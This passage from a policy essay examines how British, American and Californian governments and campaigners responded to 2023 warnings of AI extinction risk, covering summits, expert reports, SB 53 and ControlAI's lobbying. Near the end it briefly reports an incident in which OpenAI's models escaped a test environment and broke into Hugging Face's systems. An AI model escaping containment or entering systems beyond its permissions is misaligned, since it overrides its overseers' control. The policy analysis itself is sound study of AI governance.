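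The signatories also mattered. Sunak quoted the statement in full in October. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the danger and that some experts thought it would never arise, but he argued that leaders have a duty to take warnings seriously when they come from many of a technology's biggest developers. Researchers on existential risk had petitioned the British government for years with less success. One of them, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, thought the world had changed more than the quality of the lobbying had. However, the same three executives signed the statement and attended the Downing Street meeting, so the two were not independent sources.

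The response also faced few obstacles. A prime minister can call a summit, rename a taskforce and set up an institute without asking Parliament for a new law, and none of these steps obliged a company to change anything. They also suited Sunak's wish for Britain to take a leading role. The press release on the summit included figures for AI jobs and news of a new headquarters for the American company Palantir. Sunak's position on regulation had hardly changed since the white paper. He said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." The shift that Cheung describes did change what the government worked on, but it went no further than the third level of response, a process.

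It is harder to say what prompted the American executive order, which covered so many subjects that the extinction statement can't have been the only influence on it. Vice-President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the summit, urged action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks. She also announced an American safety institute, days after Sunak had promised the world's first. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described an American government unwilling to let Britain lead, and this rivalry may explain some of the timing.

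### What lasted

Biden's order was the only one of these measures that legally bound AI companies, but President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A president can sign an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without anyone else's approval.

The British government did not publish its response to the white paper consultation until February 2024. Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke (2024) pointed out in *Rishi bides his time on AI* that almost a year had passed since the government promised its light-touch approach. The government still proposed no immediate AI law.

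The British and American institutes both survived a change of government, but under new names. In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed the British one the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Technology secretary Peter Kyle called the changes a "logical next step", according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both had staff and technical skills that a new government could use, which probably protected them more than any continuing alarm about extinction did.

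The summits continued, but with a different emphasis. At the Paris meeting in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It also argued that people misusing AI would cause any given harm long before an AI system did so on its own. In June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated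 and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

The critics' case depends on four premises:

1. Officials can attend to only a few subjects at once.
2. Warnings of extinction take up some of their attention.
3. Officials would otherwise have spent that attention on the harm AI is already doing.
4. The loss is large enough to delay or weaken action on that harm.

There is little reason to doubt that attention is scarce or that the warnings used some of it in 2023. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* notes that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so attention tends to concentrate on the same subjects. The argument depends on the third premise, that the warnings drew attention away from AI's present harms. Time spent on extinction could instead come from subjects unrelated to AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics,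 which the Noema essay described as greater concerns. The warnings could also increase the total time officials give to AI, including its present harms.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse a different version, which they pieced together from critics' remarks in the media. In this version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
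- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their proposals at AI that does not yet exist.

Critics conclude that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They agree that AI executives are prominent, but executives have also been prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down dangers. They doubt that AI companies dwell on future risks, noting that Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its Gemini model unacceptable. Their example of a politician is California's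 governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

The veto is weaker evidence against the distraction argument than it looks, because that argument is about how officials spend their time as well as what they enact, and California's legislators had already spent months on the bill. The Google example is a single case of a company responding to public embarrassment. Swoboda and colleagues make a stronger case that the conclusion does not follow from the four effects. More investment, for example, could also pay for work on present harms. They accept that some trade-offs exist, such as that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for a pause.

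### Experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. The 10,800 participants were recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

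Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and another only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

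| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
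| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it more capable. The only result that favours the distraction argument came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. After correction this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

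Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence about the public, and they have some bearing on governments. Schiff's study of Twitter suggests that members of Congress sometimes take cues from public discussion. If they do, extinction warnings could draw their attention away from present harms by first changing what voters care about. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such a change, at least after one short reading.

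Their method can't show what happens inside a government, however, because participants can rate every danger highly, whereas officials have limited time, and work on extinction leaves them less of it for bias. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

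### What happened inside governments

Swoboda and colleagues also draw on evidence that Grunewald gathered in 2023 about policy, public interest and funding. Grunewald worked in AI governance, was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, and considered each piece of evidence weak on its own. After the extinction statement, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Biden's executive order, which addressed bias, fraud and job losses, is stronger evidence of attention to such problems, because introducing a bill takes little effort.

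When Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that no unmeasured event influenced both kinds of search, which is probably false. On Twitter, prominent critics of present AI harms gained followers at least as fast as before.

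Funding also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than double its largest earlier grant to the group. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so a shift in their priorities might not have affected their grants by then.

The Bletchley summit fits the critics' case better. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential danger, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that existing international processes and national policy were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of work is sensible if somebody does deal with those problems. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, argues that regulators should not sidestep these more mundane concerns.

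Academic critics have seldom supplied the missing evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) states that predictions of doom shift the focus of governance towards speculative long-term risks. But its analysis compares three manifestos, one from each of three camps in the AI debate, and does not measure what any government did.

To show displacement, researchers would need records of how officials' work changed. Suppose a unit has 12 officials working on bias and privacy and 8 on promoting the use of AI. After a warning about extinction, six people start working on that risk. If the minister hired all six from outside, the unit still has 12 people on bias and privacy. If all six came from the group promoting AI, the warning displaced promotion work, not work on present harms. The critics are right only if some of the six came from the 12, or if the minister would otherwise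 have hired the newcomers to work on bias and privacy.

In the case of the British taskforce, the promotion of AI seems to have lost out, because ministers had first meant the £100 million for building and adopting AI. The slow response to the white paper gives more reason to suspect that the summit drew attention away from AI already in use. The white paper covered how regulators should handle such AI, and the department responsible for it was also organising the summit. Staffing records could show whether the summit caused the delay or ministers preferred to wait.

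The institute stopped working on bias when its remit changed in 2025. Ministers, who were by then talking less about extinction, presented the change as a matter of security and growth. A critic could argue that the institute still kept the most serious risks and dropped the more ordinary ones, in line with the priorities the 2023 statement encouraged. Internal papers on the decision might show whether that is right.

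A stronger test would compare departments or countries before and after May 2023. Researchers could count the staff hours, spending, ministerial meetings and enforcement cases devoted to present AI harms. A fall where ministers had taken up the extinction warning, with no similar fall elsewhere, would support the distraction argument. Researchers would also have to rule out elections, budget cuts and changes of minister, which can also reduce work on present harms such as bias.

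## Two expert reports in 2025 and what governments did with them

A government that cannot study every warning itself can ask a group of experts to read the research, decide which dangers to include and how firmly to state them, and give officials a single report. Two such groups reported on advanced AI in the first half of 2025, one for about 30 governments and the other for the governor of California. They relied on much of the same evidence, but only the Californian report contributed directly to a law within months.

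### A report without recommendations

The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the scientific review that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. The UK's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024. The full *International AI Safety Report 2025* came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the next major summit, in Paris. About 100 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD had representatives on an advisory panel, and companies and civil society groups commented on drafts. The British government said that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content.

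The governments had also limited what the experts could write. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio explained that the interim version made no policy recommendations, "as requested", and the full report made none either. This probably made it easier for countries as different as China and the United States to support the project, since a summary of evidence did not commit them to any action. But it also meant that the report gave ministers no measures to adopt or reject.

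The experts could mainly sort the risks by how clear the evidence was. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the second of the two reports, summarizes how they did so. One group of risks already had clear evidence of harm, including scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. Another had evidence that was growing but still unclear, including large job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought the risks in the second group were decades away, while others thought they could cause society-wide harm within months.

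Bengio's team called the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to prepare.

The first official responses were friendly. In the UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025), technology secretary Peter Kyle spoke first about growth and public services, then said safety must be "baked in from the outset". The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, expected the findings to inform discussions in Paris.

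Observers saw little sign that Bengio's report informed discussion at the summit. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report* described it as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules", and said that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Knott wrote in a set of lecture slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, that the report was meant to inform discussion at the summit and that this "didn't happen". These are only two people's impressions, but they fit the British and American governments' turn away from safety that month.

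Changes of government explain the report's lack of effect better than late publication does, because governments had been able to read the interim version for nine months. The prime minister who commissioned the report had lost office in July 2024, and Trump had been president for nine days when it appeared. The people who had backed the project at Bletchley no longer led either the British or the American government.

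Britain nevertheless went on providing the secretariat, and Bengio stayed on as chair. The second edition, which involved more than 100 experts, came out on 3 February 2026. It again made no specific recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). Its publishers timed it for a summit in New Delhi later that month, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced. The host governments had meanwhile renamed the event, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but the experts were still answering the question governments had asked in 2023. The clearest commitment governments made after the first report was to keep producing it, which is a process, the third level of response.

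### A veto and a request for advice

California's report grew out of a fight over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them.

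Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, though he accepted much of Wiener's case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, quotes his veto message. In it, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also complained that a law covering only the most advanced models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

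The same month, Newsom asked three people to study the subject: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. It also left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, because the group understood Newsom's request to be about frontier models.

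Newsom had asked for evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues responded partly by arguing for a broader definition of it. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They argued that simulations, tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and the history of other industries also count as evidence. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, stressed doubt in public while they had research showing that their products were harmful. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but they concluded that governments should require disclosure and have outsiders check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco and oil companies was unfair because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily.

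In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues added that signs of danger from weapons and loss of control had grown since March. In May, Anthropic had released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

### Which recommendations became law

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025. It dealt mostly with protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, and some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Wiener said he was watching the governor's working group closely. On 9 July, three weeks after the group's final report, he announced amendments that would write its recommendations into the bill,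 according to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors. A week later an Assembly committee added more amendments, including a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030. The technology industry had objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Much of this was gone by September. In its analysis for a second hearing, on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. They had dropped the audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate had passed the earlier, simpler bill 37 to 0. It accepted the final version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

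The table compares the working group's main ideas with the final law. Matching them is partly a matter of judgement, because the group wrote principles and options rather than draft clauses.

| Working group's idea | In SB 53? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Yes | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Disclose how companies protect unreleased models from theft | Yes | The framework covers this |
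| Disclose testing before release | Partly | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved |
| Have outsiders verify companies' claims | Barely | Large developers describe their use of outside assessors, but need no audit |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly | Protection covers employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Report harmful incidents | Yes | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
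| Protect outside researchers who test models | No | – |
| Disclose where training data came from | No | – |
| Disclose how people use models across the economy | No | – |

Legislators closely followed the advice on incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested starting with a narrow list of harms, requiring developers to report incidents and letting the public report them too, and SB 53 does all three. The bill does not cover training data, possibly because a California law signed in 2024 already did.

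Legislators were more selective in following the working group's advice on which companies to cover. The group had warned against relying on computing power alone, and against general measures of a company's size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as it said the Chinese company DeepSeek had. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The committee's July amendments set that line at $100 million, so a company with such a model and revenue of $300 million would have had to publish a safety framework. Under the final law, it only has to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. The group had also wanted officials to be able to revise the thresholds. The July version would have given the attorney general that power, but under the final law a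 state department only recommends changes to the legislature each year.

SB 53 is a binding measure, the fourth level of response, but a fairly light one. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in July that it was based on developers writing their own safety protocols, publishing them and then having to follow them. Many leading companies had already published such protocols, so much of the law made a voluntary practice mandatory. This probably helps explain why Anthropic supported it.

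### Why California used its report

A named recipient had requested each report, so that does not explain the difference between them. It mattered more whether the person who asked was still in office and could act on the answer. Newsom was still governor in June 2025 and could sign a bill into law. He had also said publicly that he wanted an analysis of this kind before he would accept regulation, so ignoring it would have been awkward.

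California also had a bill pending. The legislature had until mid-September to pass SB 53, so a recommendation made in June could become an amendment in July. In Paris, governments were negotiating a declaration, but no law or budget depended on the findings of Bengio's team. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends that governments track early signs of new AI capabilities and tie them to decision points, so that a report like Bengio's could trigger a decision.

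Whether the form of the advice mattered is harder to judge. Bengio's team could not make recommendations and the Californian group could, which fits the idea that governments use advice they can write into law. But this comparison alone is weak evidence because the two cases differ in many other ways. A state legislature already working on a bill would probably have made more use of any report than a meeting of 30 governments.

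Comparing the recommendations within California is more informative, because the recipient, bill and date were the same for all of them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but not outside researchers, though protection for researchers would have been no harder to write into law. Legislators agreed to include audits and later removed them. A clearly worded idea could get into the bill, but whether it stayed there depended on who opposed it and how much they stood to lose.

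Bengio's report also influenced California's law indirectly. Bengio reviewed the draft of the Californian report, and the working group took its account of the risks directly from his. SB 53 opens with the legislature's reasons for acting, where it names the dangers of AI-enabled "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues had used almost the same words to summarize the international report's less certain risks. The committee's July analysis also quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma. The international report changed little at the summit it was written for, but it helped to justify a law in California after the working group turned its findings into recommendations.

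### Advice as cover or delay

A more cynical account is that politicians commission advice they already mean to follow, or do so to put off a decision. Some of the evidence from California supports the first version. Newsom had endorsed safety protocols in his veto message, before the working group existed. He also signed SB 53 even though it covers only the most advanced models, a feature he had criticized in SB 1047. The simplest explanation is that he had mainly wanted a lighter law, and the report allowed him to accept one without seeming to reverse himself. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the report a "roadmap".

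In 2024, Wiener had wanted companies to publish their safety plans, but he left this out of his new bill in February. After June, he could put it back as the advice of the governor's own experts. He told the Assembly committee that he had incorporated parts of the report and then worked on further amendments with interested parties, including the administration, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The report may therefore have affected the law without changing many minds, because it gave two politicians who had disagreed a text they could both cite.

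National politics gave Newsom another reason to act. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the report came out, and *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the report as a response to the president. Congress dropped the ban. When Newsom signed SB 53, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) described the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

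Delay is a weaker explanation for requesting the reports. The governor's request did replace an immediate law with about nine months of study, and the law that followed was much narrower than SB 1047. But if he had wanted to avoid the issue, he could have asked for a slower report or vetoed the second bill. Delay fits the international report slightly better, since a review was among the easiest things for governments to agree on at Bletchley, but there was no binding measure pending for the review to delay.

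Drafts and letters exchanged between Newsom's office and the working group could show whether he had decided on a law like SB 53 before he asked for advice. Statistics on other states cannot easily answer such questions. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have led to the laws, or states that already wanted to legislate may have been more likely to set up committees.

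### Whose voices the committees heard

People who advise governments also decide what to leave out. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 American states had set up committees on AI and analysed the 18 that had published reports. Their entry for California is a 2023 report on generative AI, so the study does not cover Newsom's working group.

Industry had the strongest presence on most committees, followed by government and universities. New Jersey's committee wrote that the state should give priority to underserved communities. Of the 35 outsiders who informed its work, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google.

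The committees also wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points per topic for how fully it discussed benefits, and up to two for how fully it discussed risks. Across the 18 reports, the benefits of AI in government services scored 30 out of 36 and the risks scored 21. For agriculture, no report mentioned any risk.

They then compared the risks in the reports with those in a catalogue drawn from 65 research documents. Half of the state reports mentioned that AI can work worse for some groups of people, compared with 17% of the research documents. But only two or three of the 18 reports mentioned the graver dangers of cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, compared with 48% of the research documents, so a legislator who relied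 on these reports would not have learned that loss of control was a subject of serious research.

Migineishvili and colleagues did not test whether committees that heard more from industry wrote less about risk, so their study cannot show that companies are to blame for these gaps. Many of the committees were mainly studying how their state could use AI, whereas the catalogue consists of documents written to list risks. A state committee that invites Microsoft and local start-ups to talk about public services may never get to extreme dangers. AI companies also do not always play down such dangers. For example, some of their chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

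Committees also have good reason to hear from companies, because otherwise they would have to guess at much of what only the companies know. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they pose, and found that little of it was public. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness was 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on how people used the models.

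Governments can consult AI companies without giving them most of the places on an expert panel. Academics and policy researchers led and wrote the Californian report, while industry, universities and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the public comments. Bengio's team used a similar arrangement. Even so, much of the newest evidence of danger in the Californian report came from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models. The working group wanted outsiders to check such claims, but legislators removed audits from SB 53, so California still depends largely on what the companies choose to test.

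## Briefing legislators one at a time about superintelligence

Since late 2024, the British non-profit ControlAI has briefed legislators in person. Most legislators never ask for a report on AI and have nobody to read one for them, whereas Bengio and the Californian working group wrote for governments that had asked for their advice. ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking, because it believes nobody could control such a system.

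### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Its author, García Martínez, leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians and gave most of the briefings with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126 briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the sample were members of the House of Commons, 35% sat in the House of Lords, and 22% came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

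ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members interested in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others as well. Many accepted a 45-minute meeting, sometimes after several unanswered emails. García Martínez (2025) estimated in an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituency work. Members of the devolved legislatures had two to four, and some peers had none.

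ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short public statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. When ControlAI showed the text to some MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had met more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of them had signed.

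García Martínez found that an unknown campaigner who made an unsupported claim about extinction bore the burden of proving it. Handing parliamentarians the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of signatories worked better. Press cuttings suggested that the public cared, and parliamentarians often asked to keep them. ControlAI also brought a poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A concrete request mattered too. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain of going home "very aware and still not know what to do".

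The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because signing looked risky when no colleague had done it. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 signatures. After that, existing supporters introduced ControlAI to others, and each new signature took less work. The total had passed 100 by the time of a *Guardian* report in December 2025, which TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) summarized.

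New signatures slowed after early December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may be true of debates and questions in Parliament. There were about 25 supporters in May 2025 (one in three of 70), so reaching 100 by early December took about 11 new signatures a month. The total was 125 on 5 May 2026, an increase of at most five a month since December. Perhaps the most willing parliamentarians had already signed, or ControlAI was by then putting more effort into a ban.

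### How much a signature is worth

These figures come from the organisation that ran the campaign and cover only parliamentarians who had agreed to a meeting. Unlike Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, the campaign had no comparison group. In Zelizer's experiment, the comparison group showed that most of the support for the bills would have existed without a briefing. Few British parliamentarians would have signed ControlAI's statement without being asked, but nobody knows how many would have signed after an email alone.

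Signing also committed legislators to little. The statement does not mention a ban, and it reports what experts have said about extinction without requiring signatories to agree, although García Martínez treats signing as acknowledging the risk. The government had already promised binding regulation, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their party to keep its promise.

The most detailed outside assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. It isn't fully independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The writers disclose this and invite criticism.

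lgonza and a co-author put ControlAI's success rate at 48.5% among politicians who did not already support it before a meeting. Applied to all of its roughly 160 meetings, that rate would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email or had already decided, and so did not need a briefing. The two attribute only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails, so colleagues probably did persuade one another, as García Martínez says.

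The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. The table counts only MPs and covers the three campaigns that make the clearest comparison.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
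| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI's pace was ordinary for a successful campaign, although its subject was much less familiar and only about three of its staff worked on Parliament. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over 100 staff and got some 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The Big Ask asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which is easy. But a climate bill was in the government's programme 18 months after that campaign began, and it became law in 2008.

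### From signatures to a bill

Some of ControlAI's supporters did more than sign. In December 2025, MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and articles. The House of Lords discussed the danger in two debates in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. The next month, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, made the case to a wider audience in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

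In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. ControlAI helped to draft it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Lord Clement-Jones, another of its supporters, proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

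On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to ControlAI's founder (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). ControlAI had drafted this too. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to cause serious damage to national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such a system, and seek an international ban. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that politicians in Washington had proposed similar legislation.

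Ministers did not support any of this. They rejected the shutdown power, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which also expected Sobel's bill to make little progress after its second reading, due on 13 November. It was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government backing, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

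ControlAI had therefore helped to put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda, the second level of response, but had not obtained the binding regulation it called for in its first statement. The letter to Burnham is better evidence of conviction than the 125 signatures, because its signatories asked their government to do something it did not want to do.

It is harder to say how much of this ControlAI caused. Its staff drafted the bill and worked on the amendment, so neither would have existed in the same form without them. The wider attention also had other causes. García Martínez mentions sexual deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) connects Sobel's bill with several incidents that summer, including one where OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The incidents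 came too late to explain the January debates or the March amendment, but they probably helped the September letter. In Kingdon's terms, they opened a policy window when ControlAI had a proposal ready.

The Canadian campaign went further, reaching the third level. One ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

In Britain, AI companies had much better access than ControlAI to the people who decide policy. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside industry combined had 28. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI was mainly trying to reach backbenchers.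 But backbenchers can't pass a law against the government's wishes unless a large number of them rebel.

### A hundred other priorities in Washington

A researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in May 2023, had already tried the same method in Washington, holding 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff that May and June. The researcher, who writes as Orpheus, described the meetings in an online dialogue (Orpheus and hath, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*).

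Orpheus had expected ridicule, but the staffers were open-minded and grateful for someone who would answer basic questions. Many already found the danger plausible, but they had about a hundred other priorities and were typically glad that somebody else was working on it. About one office in ten was seriously interested in legislation. Orpheus judged that only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. Many asked to see draft legislation, which Orpheus did not have.

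The staffers in these meetings noticed the warning, and many believed it, but few put it on their office's agenda. Orpheus seldom stressed loss of control, and later regretted it.

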